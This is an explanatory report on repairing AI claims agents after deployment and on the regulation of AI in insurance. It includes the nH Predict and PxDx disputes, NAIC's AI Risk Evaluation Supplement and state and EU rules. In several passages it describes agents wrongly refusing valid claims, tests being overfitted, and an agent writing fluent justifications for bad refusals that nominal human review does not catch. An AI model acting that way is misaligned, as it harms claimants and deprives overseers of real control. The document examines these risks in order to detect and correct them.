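Before a paused agent resumes work, the insurer has to fix the fault, check that the fix hasn't broken anything else, and correct the claims the agent got wrong. *Continuous improvement* means repeating these steps for as long as the agent is in use.

### The case for improving an agent in use

The argument for releasing an imperfect agent and improving it afterwards has four premises:

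1. Testing cannot remove every error before release.
2. Some errors appear only in live use.
3. The agent and its surroundings change.
4. The deployer can repair the errors it finds without causing worse ones.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, accepts something close to the first premise for devices built on generative AI. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports the agency's concern that these devices' inputs and outputs may be too varied for extensive sample testing to work. A claims agent that reads free text has the same problem. But the insurer can use this premise to excuse only the errors that remain after good testing, not its failure to run tests it could have run.

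Zara, the job-interviewing agent that Zhang and Esposito studied, is an example for the second premise. If an applicant lost the connection and rejoined, a second recording could start and overwrite the first. Live use was likely to expose this fault because real applicants have unreliable internet connections. But a tester could also have exposed it by unplugging a cable, so an error that "appears only in live use" may be one that nobody thought to test for.

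The third premise is the easiest to accept. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) mentions updates to the underlying model as one source of change. An agent's users change too. Between March and May 2026, interviews for software jobs rose from 17% to 27% of Zara's total. Such shifts also make the fourth premise harder to satisfy, because a repair that works for one group of users may fail for the next.

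### Repairs that break something else

Zara's history is mixed evidence for the fourth premise. Micro1, which runs the agent, released three new versions between March and August. The April version had a new voice model, a rewritten speech component and several hundred fewer lines of instructions. In the two batches of interviews after this release, the average score was 0.20 standard deviations higher than in the two batches before, and the score for conversation structure was 0.37 higher. But the rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points, and reviewers' overall impression fell by 0.43 standard deviations.

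The new version may have fixed some faults and introduced a worse one. The overwritten recordings could also explain part of the rise in critical failures. Zhang and Esposito compared only four batches, which is too few for a reliable test, so even the improvement in the average could be due to chance.

The 16 July release did not change the average score. The 29 July release raised it by 0.12 standard deviations, with no detectable change in critical failures. Over the whole period, the share of interviews with a conversation-structure fault fell from 63% to 23%, and the share with a response-delay fault fell from 28% to 11%. Engineers had worked on the parts of the agent that improved, and the parts they hadn't worked on stayed about the same. This suggests that some of the repairs worked, although several of the unchanged parts had little room to improve.

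Some attempted repairs never reached applicants. In June, engineers working on dropped connections added a reconnection step that introduced a timing fault. They then added a program to rescue stuck interviews, but it took ten seconds to start, and they removed it a week later. Around the same time, reviewers' overall impression of the pre-release version fell sharply. The fall began three weeks before the first of these changes, so the changes can't explain all of it. Still, it was much better for reviewers to encounter this version than for applicants to encounter it in a job interview.

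Adding a rule to an agent's instructions can also do harm. Huo and colleagues cite a study of about 10,000 coding-agent trajectories in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan. The fourth premise is therefore reasonable only if the deployer tests each repair for side effects.

### One error from discovery to redress

Suppose the motor insurer's policy excludes accidents that happen while the driver is carrying passengers for payment. The policy's next paragraph makes an exception for passengers who only share the cost of the journey. A claimant who takes petrol money from two colleagues is therefore covered, but the agent proposes to refuse her claim.

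**Collecting failures.** In one month, the insurer learns of eight such errors. Handlers rejected five of the proposed refusals, two claimants won appeals, and an audit found the eighth. Staff attach the trajectory to each report, as Huo and colleagues recommend.

**Grouping by cause.** The eight claims first appear among 60 wrongly proposed refusals, which have several causes. In some, the agent misread a date, and in others it relied on the wrong garage report. Staff need to find the step where each run went wrong, which may come well before the visible error. Huo and colleagues give the example of a bad decision at step 7 that only becomes apparent at step 50. They also report that even leading models are poor at identifying the faulty step.

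AgentRx has a model write rules that a correct run should satisfy and check each step against them. A useful rule here would require the agent to see every exception to a clause before relying on that clause. The eight runs break this rule at step 4, where the policy search tool returns the exclusion but cuts off the exception that follows. The agent doesn't propose the refusal until step 9, so someone who read only the end of the run would probably blame the model.

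Staff can check this diagnosis by rerunning the eight claims from step 4 with isolated copies of the tools, changing only whether the agent receives the shortened or the full text of the clause. They run each claim five times with each version. The agent proposes a refusal in 38 of 40 runs with the shortened text and in 3 of 40 with the full text. The search tool is therefore the main cause, but the agent also occasionally misreads the full clause.

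**Ranking by harm and frequency.** Now that staff know the cause, they can search all the trajectories for it instead of relying on complaints. They find that handlers approve about 20 wrongful refusals of this kind each month.

| Cause | Errors a month | Average loss | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool cuts off an exception | 20 | £1,500 | £30,000 |
| Agent repeats a payment after a timeout | 10 | £300 | £3,000 |
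| Agent asks for documents already in the file | 300 | £5 | £1,500 |
| Agent pays the wrong person | 1 | £400 | £400 |

Huo and colleagues suggest ranking reports by frequency and business impact. Wrongful refusals save the insurer money, so the table uses losses to everyone affected instead of business impact. Even so, the insurer shouldn't leave payments to the wrong person until last, since they can expose private information and may point to a fault that could affect many more claims.

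**Choosing a repair.** There are six places to intervene.

| Repair | What it would mean here | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tell the agent to look for exceptions | The tool may still hide them |
| Tool | Return each exclusion with its exceptions | Longer text may confuse the agent |
| Data | Store exclusions and exceptions together | Staff must rework every policy document |
| Permission | Stop the agent from proposing refusals under this clause | Handlers get more work |
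| Model | Switch to a model that notices incomplete text | Every kind of claim needs testing again |
| Taking the task away | Have people handle all claims with paying passengers | The insurer loses the agent's help on valid claims too |

The insurer withdraws the permission the same day, which protects claimants while engineers work on the tool. Changing the model would be a poor choice, because it could affect every claim when only about 30 have the fault.

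**Running regression tests.** A *regression test* repeats an earlier test to check whether a change has broken something that worked before. Engineers run 1,500 varied claims through the old and new versions. The old version gets 1,470 right and the new one 1,473, but comparing the claims one by one shows that the repair fixed nine and broke six. The tool now also returns neighbouring exclusions, and the agent sometimes applies the wrong one. For each claim whose result changed, staff should run the test several more times, because an erratic agent can fail a claim even when the system hasn't changed.

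The engineers alter the tool again so that it returns only the relevant exclusion and its exceptions. This version breaks none of the 1,500 claims. But by the rule of three, the repair could break up to 0.2% of claims, or 20 a month, which is as many as it fixes. So a test of this size can't show that the repair does more good than harm, even if no claims break.

The insurer can get stronger evidence if the repair is narrow. Suppose software confirms that the tool's output has changed for only 400 claims a month. The engineers can then test the agent on 600 past claims of that kind. If it breaks none, the upper limit is 0.5% of 400, or two claims a month. A new model changes the agent's behaviour on every claim, so the engineers couldn't narrow the test this way.

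**Requalification** means testing a changed system on fresh held-out cases before it keeps or regains its authority. The engineers used the eight original claims to design the repair, so those claims are no longer fresh and join the regression tests instead. The insurer tests the agent on 200 other claims that involve exceptions. The agent gets them all right, so its failure rate on such claims is probably below 1.5%.

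**Releasing in stages.** At first, a senior handler checks each refusal the agent proposes under the clause. The agent then returns to the ordinary review process.

**Correcting past cases.** The fault began four months earlier, when someone shortened the tool's replies to save money. At 20 a month, the agent has wrongly refused 80 claims, and appeals have corrected only eight. The insurer searches its trajectories for every claim where the tool cut off the exception, and a handler who did not approve the original refusal decides each one again. The search should include claims that people withdrew after the agent told them they were probably not covered, because those won't appear in the list of refusals.

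The remaining 72 claimants are owed about £108,000 in total. Some will also have paid for a hire car or borrowed money for repairs. The insurer should pay them without waiting for a complaint, correct any record that affects their future premiums, and explain the mistake in a letter. If the insurer had deleted the trajectories, it would have to review every refusal under the exclusion.

### Agents that learn from their own errors

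Some of this work can be automated. Huo and colleagues distinguish repairing a single run from storing a lesson for later runs. In a method called Reflexion, the agent writes down why an attempt failed and reads the note before trying again. AgentDebug finds the faulty step and restarts the run from there with an explanation of the error. The retry's success depends heavily on whether AgentDebug found the right step.

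Huo and colleagues recommend trying such a recovery before escalating a case to a person. That suits a coding agent, which can often rewrite a program several times before anyone uses it. The claims agent can safely retry a policy search, but retrying won't recover a payment it has already made. The insurer should therefore allow automatic retries only before an action takes effect.

Other methods, such as SkillRL and Trace2Skill (both from 2026), extract lessons from an agent's past runs and store them as skills, which are reusable instructions for new tasks. Huo and colleagues report that a related method, SE-Agent, consistently improved results on multi-step coding tasks. But their article is a position paper and contains no measurements of its own showing that stored lessons make an agent more reliable in live use.

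A stored lesson can also be wrong, too broad or too narrow. If a handler corrects the agent with "petrol money is fine", the agent may start paying claims from unlicensed taxi drivers. If she writes "petrol money from two colleagues on the way to work is fine", the agent may refuse a claimant who was driving friends to a wedding. Huo and colleagues ask who audits an agent that changes its own behaviour, but don't answer the question. The insurer could treat each new lesson as a proposed change to the configured system and keep it out of live use until it passes the same regression tests as an engineer's repair.

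### When evaluation has no value

Zhang and Esposito prove that evaluation is worthless if the company can't change its repairs in response. In their model, the losses from an agent's failures depend only on the agent's reliability and the company's repairs. If the company makes the same repairs whatever an evaluation shows, the evaluation doesn't change these losses, and the company still has to pay the reviewers.

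A second result concerns how many repairs the company can make. Suppose an agent has two suspected faults, exactly one of which is real, and each is equally likely to be the real one. The real fault causes a loss of 10, and each repair costs 1. An evaluation identifies the real fault.

| Repairs the company can make | Net gain without evaluation | Net gain with evaluation | Value of evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
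| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Two | 8 | 9 | 1 |

Without an evaluation, a company that can make only one repair has to guess which one to make, so it gains 5 on average and pays 1. If it can make both repairs, it will fix the real fault anyway, and the evaluation only saves the cost of the unnecessary repair. In this example, evaluation is therefore most valuable when engineers have time for some repairs but not all of them.

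Micro1 received new findings about every two weeks but released only three new versions in five months. That suggests its engineers couldn't keep up with the findings, although the company may have deliberately combined many changes in each release. A company short of engineering time might gain more by hiring an engineer than by paying for more reviews.

The result applies to losses that a repair could prevent and doesn't count compensation. If the motor insurer's supplier refused to fix the search tool, an audit could still identify the 72 claimants so that they could get their money. Pausing the agent would also help, even if nobody could repair it.

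These results come from a mathematical model and don't show that evaluation made Zara better. Zhang and Esposito looked for a connection between evaluations and the timing of code changes. Of 27 groups of changes, 63% came within seven days of a reviewer completing an evaluation, compared with 67% expected by chance. The test was weak, detecting a connection only 37% of the time in a simulation where every change followed a finding. No entry in the change log mentions an evaluation finding.

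To find out whether evaluation helps, a company would have to record which finding led to each repair and deliberately vary how much it evaluates over time. Evaluating the agent in only some regions and comparing them with the rest wouldn't work, because all regions would receive the same repairs.

### Which changes require requalification

The insurer should requalify an agent after any change that could alter how it handles an important case. The amount of testing depends on how many claims the change could affect and how serious the errors would be.

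| Change | Testing before release |
|---|---|
| New logo on letters | A check that the letters still display properly |
| Search tool returns more of each clause | Regression tests and fresh claims that involve those clauses |
| Payment limit rises from £500 to £1,000 | Fresh claims between £500 and £1,000, and tests for misuse |
| Supplier replaces the model | Full requalification and a period of shadow running |
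| Agent starts handling home insurance | The whole release process for the new work |

Raising the payment limit may take an engineer less time than changing the logo, but it gives the agent authority over claims that the original test did not cover.

A supplier's silent update is harder to handle because the insurer discovers it only after the new model has started handling claims. If the weekly rerun of old claims suggests that the model has changed, the insurer should first remove the agent's power to take actions that are hard to undo. It can then requalify the system while people approve the agent's work. The supplier may no longer offer the old model, so the contract should require notice of changes and access to the old model for long enough to test the new one.

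Regulators haven't settled what to require in this situation. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with comments due by 19 October. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI*, the FDA is asking how its expectations should apply when a device's manufacturer doesn't control the underlying model.

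### The FDA's change plans

US medical device law offers a model for planned repairs. A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) lets the agency approve some changes in advance, together with the tests they must pass. Under *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in December 2022, the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

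The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024. It recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that the guidance also includes six scenarios showing when a plan can cover a change and when the manufacturer needs a new application.

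The earlier version, transcribed in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), describes more fully how a plan works. The manufacturer sets its acceptance criteria in advance and tests each change on data it did not use to train or tune the model. The test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply training data. The plan can cover both manual and automatic changes.

The motor-claims agent is not a medical device, but its insurer could write a similar plan.

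| Part of the plan | Example for the motor-claims agent |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The search tool may return more of a policy clause, but the model and payment limit stay the same |
| Modification protocol | The new version must break none of 600 affected claims and get 200 fresh claims right |
| Impact assessment | The agent should refuse fewer valid claims but may pay some excluded ones, so a handler checks those payments for a month |

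With this plan, the insurer could have repaired the search tool without a new debate about what evidence to require. The plan would not cover replacing the model. Even without foreseeing the exact error, the insurer could have expected that engineers would one day need to adjust how much text the tool returns.

The law also prevents a gradual decline in one respect. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the manufacturer has since changed the existing device under a plan, the FDA must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally cleared. An insurer should likewise compare each update with the version that last passed full qualification. Otherwise it could accept ten updates, each half a percentage point less accurate than the one before, and end up with an agent that is five points less accurate. Innolitics' *FDA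 Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* describes a similar proposal to retest modified devices and compare the results with those from before they went on the market.

These plans have little track record with anything like an AI agent. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the FDA does not appear to have authorised any generative AI device yet. The plans are also optional, and Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that most manufacturers of AI devices don't use them. A plan takes work to write and helps only with changes the manufacturer can describe in advance, which is a serious limitation for an agent whose next important error may be unexpected.

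### Objections to repairing agents in use

A company could use the promise of later repairs to justify releasing an agent that isn't ready. The US statute addresses this problem by allowing the FDA to approve a change plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes. The insurer can adopt the same rule and give no credit for future repairs when it decides whether to release the agent. If the agent misses its reliability target, the insurer should not release it, even if the engineers expect to fix it by the summer.

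Critics can also object that the first customers bear the harm while later customers get the better agent. Staged release reduces the number of people harmed, but it does not help those who still are. A fault that causes 0.2% of claims to be wrongly refused would affect about one person in a trial of 500 claims, compared with 20 a month in full use. There is also a 37% chance that the fault would not appear in the trial at all.

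Human handlers also make mistakes, so early customers may be no worse off than before, but the insurer can claim this only if it has compared the agent with its handlers. Because the insurer gets the savings from using an agent, it should pay for the agent's errors, including those that nobody reports. Compensation works reasonably well for an unpaid repair bill, but poorly when an agent renews a dangerous prescription. In that kind of work, a doctor should keep approving the agent's decisions until there is much stronger evidence that it can act alone.

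The last objection is that repeated repairs can fit an agent to its tests without making it better at its job. Suppose engineers try 20 versions on the same 500 claims, and all 20 have a true success rate of 94%. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 96% by luck. The engineers will probably choose that version and believe they have improved the agent.

Fresh held-out claims would expose the mistake, because the chosen version would tend to score about 94% again. But only about 30 claims a month involve passengers who share costs, so collecting 200 fresh ones would take nearly seven months. The insurer can instead use older claims that the engineers have never seen, or claims from another branch. It should also limit how many versions it tries on each set, and withhold authority over these claims from the agent when there are no fresh cases to test it on.

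## Insurers that use agents to handle claims and policies

The motor insurer in the running example lets its agent pay small claims on its own. Allianz gave its agents less authority when it introduced them in Australia in July 2025. Its system, Project Nemo, handles claims under A$500 for food that spoiled in a power cut. Its seven agents include one that checks the policy, one that compares the claim with weather records and one that looks for fraud. The agents recommend whether to pay, and Allianz says that a claims handler always makes the final decision.

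Allianz also says that Project Nemo cut the time to process and settle these claims by 80%. The company's figure measures only speed, and claimants would also want to know how often the agents get the amount wrong compared with the handlers who did the work before. Spoiled food claims are a sensible place to start because the sums are small and weather records can confirm the storm.

### Suggestion, triage and decision

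An insurer that "uses agents for claims" may have anything from a search tool to a system that sends money. US state regulators write common standards through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose definitions help separate these cases. In version 5.0 of its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, *support* means the system provides information without suggesting a decision, *augmentation* means it suggests an answer or advises a person who decides, and *automation* means no person intervenes.

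By these definitions, Project Nemo augments a handler's decision. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, describes its Life Guide Scout as an assistant that uses its manual to answer questions from underwriters, who decide whether to insure someone and on what terms. The assistant provides support if it only quotes the manual, and augmentation if it recommends terms. The US insurer Lemonade automates more. It advertises that its software pays some simple claims within seconds, though it said in 2021 that it does not let AI reject claims. All these descriptions come from the companies, and none includes how often a person disagrees with the software.

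Triage, or sorting claims into queues, is harder to classify because a person may still decide every claim, but the sorting can take effect without anyone checking it. If the software sends a valid claim to the fraud team, the claimant may wait weeks for money that a neighbour with the same damage received in a day.

The motor-claims agent looks up policies for handlers, proposes refusals, pays for windscreens and chooses which claims to escalate. Version 5.0 of the Supplement has one field for whether a model automates, augments or supports. The insurer should fill it in separately for each action, because a single entry of "augments" would leave out the payments, and "automates" would wrongly suggest that the agent can refuse claims.

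Insurers' most contested uses of AI are in health insurance. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026), from the health-policy research organisation KFF, health insurers can use AI to flag suspicious bills, compare a patient's treatment with standards drawn from claims data, and review requests for *prior authorisation*, the insurer's approval before treatment. KFF asks who reviews the AI's work and how they can override it. The answers matter more here than in a claim for spoiled food, because a patient may go without treatment while the insurer decides.

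### Five kinds of error

| Error | Example from the motor insurer | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusal | The agent overlooks an exception and a handler approves the refusal | The claimant, if she knows her policy |
| Delay | The agent keeps asking for an estimate already in the file | The claimant |
| Overpayment | The agent pays £480 on an invoice for £280 | Finance staff |
| Unfair discrimination | The agent demands more evidence from drivers in one district | Hardly anyone, since each driver sees only her own claim |
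| Wrong advice at sale | The agent tells a courier that an ordinary policy covers deliveries | The courier, after an accident |

Delay can have the same effect as a refusal without being recorded as one. If a claimant gives up after the third request for the same document, the insurer's records show that she withdrew her claim. The insurer should therefore measure the time to payment and examine why claimants withdraw.

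Wrong advice at sale can stay hidden for years, because a courier who was sold the wrong policy has no reason to question it until he crashes. The monthly audit of finished claims won't find it either. The insurer needs to audit sales conversations separately and keep records of them for at least as long as someone could claim on the policy. If the agent promised cover that the policy doesn't include, the insurer may face the argument that succeeded against Air Canada, that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers.

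Insurers often treat customers differently, and much of this is lawful, such as charging young drivers more because they have more accidents. Discrimination is generally unfair when the risk doesn't justify it or the law forbids it. Unfair discrimination can arise even without data on race or religion. KFF describes a commercial algorithm that helped decide which patients got extra care by using past health spending as a measure of need. Black patients received the same risk scores as white patients who were less sick, because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable conditions. An agent that demands extra evidence from districts with many past fraud investigations could make the same mistake.

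An insurer can expose some bias in an agent's decisions by submitting the same claim twice with one irrelevant detail changed. It can also compare the refusal rates of different groups, but it would need about 2,500 claims from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true rates were 6% and 8%. One group might have a higher rate because it filed more claims that the policy excludes, so auditors would have to check whether its refusals were also wrong more often.

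### Why overpayments come to light first

An overpayment leaves a record that several people have reason to check. Finance staff match payments to invoices, and managers watch the total cost of claims. Insurers call the money they lose through poor claims handling *leakage*. A wrongful refusal leaves no payment to match, and it appears in the accounts as a saving. If engineers fix only the errors that show up as losses, they improve the accounts without helping the claimants whom the insurer wrongly refused.

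A random audit of all claims corrects this only partly, because refusals are rare. Suppose the insurer refuses 600 of its 10,000 claims a month. An audit of 300 random claims will include about 18 refusals. If 5% of refusals are wrong, there is a 40% chance that those 18 contain no wrongful refusal.

The insurer should draw a separate sample of refusals. If auditors re-decide 300 of them and find 15 wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. At 600 refusals a month, that is about 18 to 48 wrongful refusals. The insurer should sample withdrawn claims and unusually low payments in the same way, and report claimants' losses alongside its own.

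### The disputes over nH Predict and PxDx

The best-known disputes over automated refusals concern two US health insurers. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued one of them, UnitedHealth, alleging that it used estimates from a tool called nH Predict to stop paying for care even when the patients' own doctors disagreed. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care, for example in a nursing home, after leaving hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run within the public insurance scheme for older Americans.

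UnitedHealth responds that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The company describes the tool as a guide to what care a patient may need, and says it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that would let staff use their own judgement to change the length by about five hours either way.

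In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. The plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the court could consider whether UnitedHealth had kept that promise.

The often-quoted 90% error rate for nH Predict comes from a lawsuit, which alleges that 90% of the refusals patients appealed were overturned. According to the same complaint, about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. At least 18 refusals would then be wrong, but we can't tell from the appeals how many of the 9,980 unappealed refusals were also wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 90% far too high an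 estimate for all refusals. But many patients were old, ill and unlikely to fight, so the small number of appeals doesn't show that the remaining refusals were right.

PxDx, a simpler system, compares the code for a test or procedure with the code for the patient's diagnosis and flags claims where the combination doesn't meet Cigna's rules. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used it to refuse more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

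Cigna says that PxDx only sorts codes, does not use AI, and applies to common, inexpensive procedures. It adds that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care. This fairly distinguishes PxDx from nH Predict, although a patient may still receive a bill. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over PxDx to continue. The plaintiffs argue that their plans promised a decision by a medical director, and that a doctor who signs off refusals in bulk without opening the files has not made that decision.

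Both rulings came early in the cases, when judges generally assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so they don't establish whether either tool refused valid claims, or how often.

nH Predict makes a prediction and PxDx applies fixed rules, and people or other software do the rest, so neither tool is an agent. An agent can read the whole file and notice a doctor's letter that PxDx would ignore, which could help the claimant. But it can also write a fluent justification for a bad refusal.

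The disputes about human review do apply to agents. An insurer that promises a human decision needs more than a signature as evidence that a person made it. At 1.2 seconds a claim, a handler could approve all 600 of the motor insurer's monthly refusals in 12 minutes. A target like the one STAT reported would also discourage handlers from overriding the agent.

### The Model Bulletin and the Supplement

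States regulate most insurance in the US. In December 2023, the NAIC adopted its Model Bulletin on AI, which each state's regulator can issue as its own guidance. According to Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus*, the bulletin confirms that existing insurance laws apply to AI systems and sets expectations for governance, documentation, testing and the oversight of suppliers. In the about 24 states that have adopted it, an insurer can't excuse an unlawful refusal by blaming its software.

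The AI Risk Evaluation Supplement gives examiners four optional questionnaires for checking whether insurers have in place what the Bulletin describes. Examiners can use them when they review an insurer's finances or its treatment of customers. The table combines NAIC's version 5.0 with the version 7.0 changes described in Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026).

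| Exhibit | What the insurer supplies | Change in version 7.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems and models in each part of the business, with an inventory | Insurers with an inventory can first ask whether it is sufficient |
| B | How it governs AI, including suppliers, staff training and complaints | The checklist accepts a contact or team in place of a list of experts |
| C | The version, purpose, limitations and testing of each high-risk model | No separate question on agents |
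| D | The data that each model uses and where they come from | Covers only high-risk models |

According to NAIC minutes, twelve states began piloting the Supplement in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* reports that some states built the Supplement into planned examinations while others sent it as a separate questionnaire, and that each could change the questions. This flexibility probably helped regulators learn which questions insurers misunderstood. It also means the pilot can't show whether examiners who use the Supplement catch more faults than those who don't.

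Version 7.0 adds guidance on human review, aimed particularly at agents. Regulators should consider:

- whether the reviewer has real authority to reverse, change or escalate a decision, and whether overrides happen and leave a record
- whether the reviewer has the experience and qualifications to evaluate how the AI tool performs
- whether the design of the review supports effective oversight, and whether the insurer can show that it works, for example through override and escalation rates

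These questions would have been useful in both health-insurance disputes. A Cigna doctor is qualified to judge a medical claim and has the authority to pay it, so a regulator who asked only about authority and competence might have been satisfied. Asking whether the review works would lead an examiner to look into the reported average of 1.2 seconds spent on each claim.

The suggested measures are weak, though, because a low override rate can result from inattentive handlers as well as from an excellent agent. Insurers would get better evidence by deliberately inserting errors and measuring the share that handlers catch.

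Examiners also don't have to accept an insurer's description of its own controls. Legal 500 reports that version 7.0 pairs questions with requests for supporting documents. If an insurer writes that handlers can override the agent, the examiner can ask for the log of overrides. The working group declined to adopt the formal evidence standards that several commenters proposed. Examiners use existing NAIC handbooks to decide when an answer needs supporting evidence, so two states may demand different amounts of proof.

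The working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at NAIC's autumn meeting in Dallas from 14 to 17 November (Dechert, *NAIC Fall Meeting*, 2026). Legal 500's article is dated 18 November but still describes adoption as a plan, so it doesn't show whether the vote took place or what the result was. The vote may matter less than it seems for an insurer in a pilot state, because regulators there have already used earlier versions in examinations under their existing powers. Coverager notes that the Supplement is neither a new law nor a certificate that a product is safe.

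### What industry and consumer advocates want

Before the pilot began, Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups had criticised the project heavily from the start. By the autumn of 2026 much of the argument was about scope. The working group received more than 20 comment letters on version 6.0, from trade associations, suppliers and consultants on AI governance. Legal 500 describes the industry's reaction to the resulting changes as generally positive.

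One change lets regulators leave out some simpler predictive models, including rule-based systems and fixed formulas, because insurers already explain such models when they file their prices with the state. That makes sense for a pricing formula but not for a tool that refuses claims, which would not normally appear in a price filing. PxDx, as Cigna describes it, is a rule-based system. The exclusion is at the regulator's discretion and model type is only one factor, so an examiner could still ask about such a tool, and should, because the harm to a patient doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software was.

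Version 7.0 also drops a question, which industry groups had opposed, about testing for "proxy relationships", where a seemingly neutral detail stands in for something like race. Companies may reasonably object that proxies are hard to define, because almost every fact about a person correlates with some protected characteristic. But the algorithm that KFF describes went wrong because of such a relationship, and a general question about testing may not lead an insurer to look for one.

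Industry also wanted "Adverse Consumer Impact" to cover only effects that break regulatory standards, and worried that a lawful price increase would otherwise count, but Version 7.0 leaves that limit out. Leaving it out seems right for an inquiry, because an examiner often can't tell whether a refusal was lawful until she has looked at it.

While NAIC was drafting the Model Bulletin in 2023, the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, made the more basic criticism that the bulletin concentrated on insurers' procedures and did not require them to test outcomes for consumers. NORC (2024), a research organisation, also presented slides to NAIC that listed biased training data and misaligned incentives among the concerns about AI in health insurers' decisions on treatment. The Center's criticism still applies in part to the Supplement. An insurer could have a written programme, a responsible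 committee and an inventory, and 5% of its claim denials could still be wrong. Exhibit C does cover accuracy and unfair discrimination, but insurers decide for themselves which of their models are high-risk, and there is no required error rate.

The definition of *materiality* in NAIC's version 5.0 adds to the problem. It is the dollar amount above which an examiner would see the insurer's financial position differently. The faulty search tool in the earlier example left 72 claimants short by a total of about £108,000, a negligible sum in a large insurer's accounts. According to minutes from NAIC (2026), one regulator argued at a December 2025 meeting that financial risk and consumer harm are too closely linked to separate. They are linked, but wrongful refusals can improve an insurer's finances for years before a lawsuit or a fine. An examiner should therefore judge harm to consumers by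 how many people it affects and how badly, regardless of the total amount of money involved.

### State laws on medical refusals

Some states have gone beyond guidance. In California, a law in force since January 2025 allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to decide that treatment isn't medically necessary. The law covers AI, algorithms and other software tools, so it applies even if an insurer calls its system a simple sorting tool. These tools must also consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on data about groups.

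A 2025 Texas law forbids using an automated system to make a medical refusal "wholly or partly". The law seems to allow an agent that gathers records for a doctor, but it might not allow one that drafts the refusal. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each refusal personally, without relying solely on somebody else's recommendation.

These laws protect against the clearest abuse, a refusal that no doctor has considered. They are less effective when a doctor considers the refusal for two minutes with a persuasive summary in front of her, because none of them sets a minimum time per case. They also cover only health insurance, so California's would not stop a motor insurer from letting an agent refuse claims.

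Colorado has an unusually broad law from 2021 against unfair discrimination through insurers' algorithms and outside data. Mondaq calls it the only state to have imposed new requirements through legislation, but that overlooks other states if laws on medical refusals count. Other states are considering their own rules. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, December 2026) reports that insurers there would also need a way to halt unauthorised AI actions, which matters more for an agent that can make payments than for a tool that only produces a fraud score. California's insurance department has begun a survey on the responsible use of AI and scheduled a public workshop for 15 December, according to NewsBreak's *California Insurance Commissioner Lara Launches Statewide Effort to Establish Consumer Safeguards*.

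### Which insurance uses are high-risk in the EU

The only insurance-specific use that the EU AI Act lists as high-risk is assessing risk and setting prices for individual people in life and health insurance. This would include an agent that decides what a diabetic pays for life cover. The category does not cover motor or home insurance, or claims handling, even in health insurance. The omission of health claims is odd, because refusing to cover an operation can harm a patient far more than charging a higher premium.

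The amendments of July 2026 postponed the duties for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Insurers will then need effective human oversight, logs and monitoring for these systems. They will also have to assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it, a duty that most private companies with high-risk systems don't have.

An insurer whose agent falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category still has legal duties. EU data-protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. When the law permits such a decision under a contract, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. In August 2025, the European insurance authority, EIOPA, issued an opinion on how existing insurance law applies to AI systems outside the high-risk category. EIOPA recommends controls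 in proportion to the risk, including documentation, fairness and human oversight. A motor insurer would be wrong to classify its claims agent as low-risk merely because the AI Act doesn't list it.

### A file for the examiner

Suppose the motor insurer also sells policies in Connecticut, and an examiner there asks about its claims agent. The insurer should first settle the agent's risk level. Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* reports five considerations from a presentation to regulators in August 2026: how important the decision is, how much autonomy the system has, whether the insurer can reconstruct what it did, how quickly its behaviour can change, and how far the insurer depends on outside companies. Although most of the agent's claims are for windscreens, it pays claims without approval and runs on a supplier's model that may change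 overnight, so the insurer should rate it high-risk.

Version 5.0 of NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* made the request for a model inventory explicit, according to the NAIC staff's summary of changes. The inventory is a good start for the file, but a list of models won't show what the agent can do. The insurer should describe the whole configured system and attach evidence for each statement.

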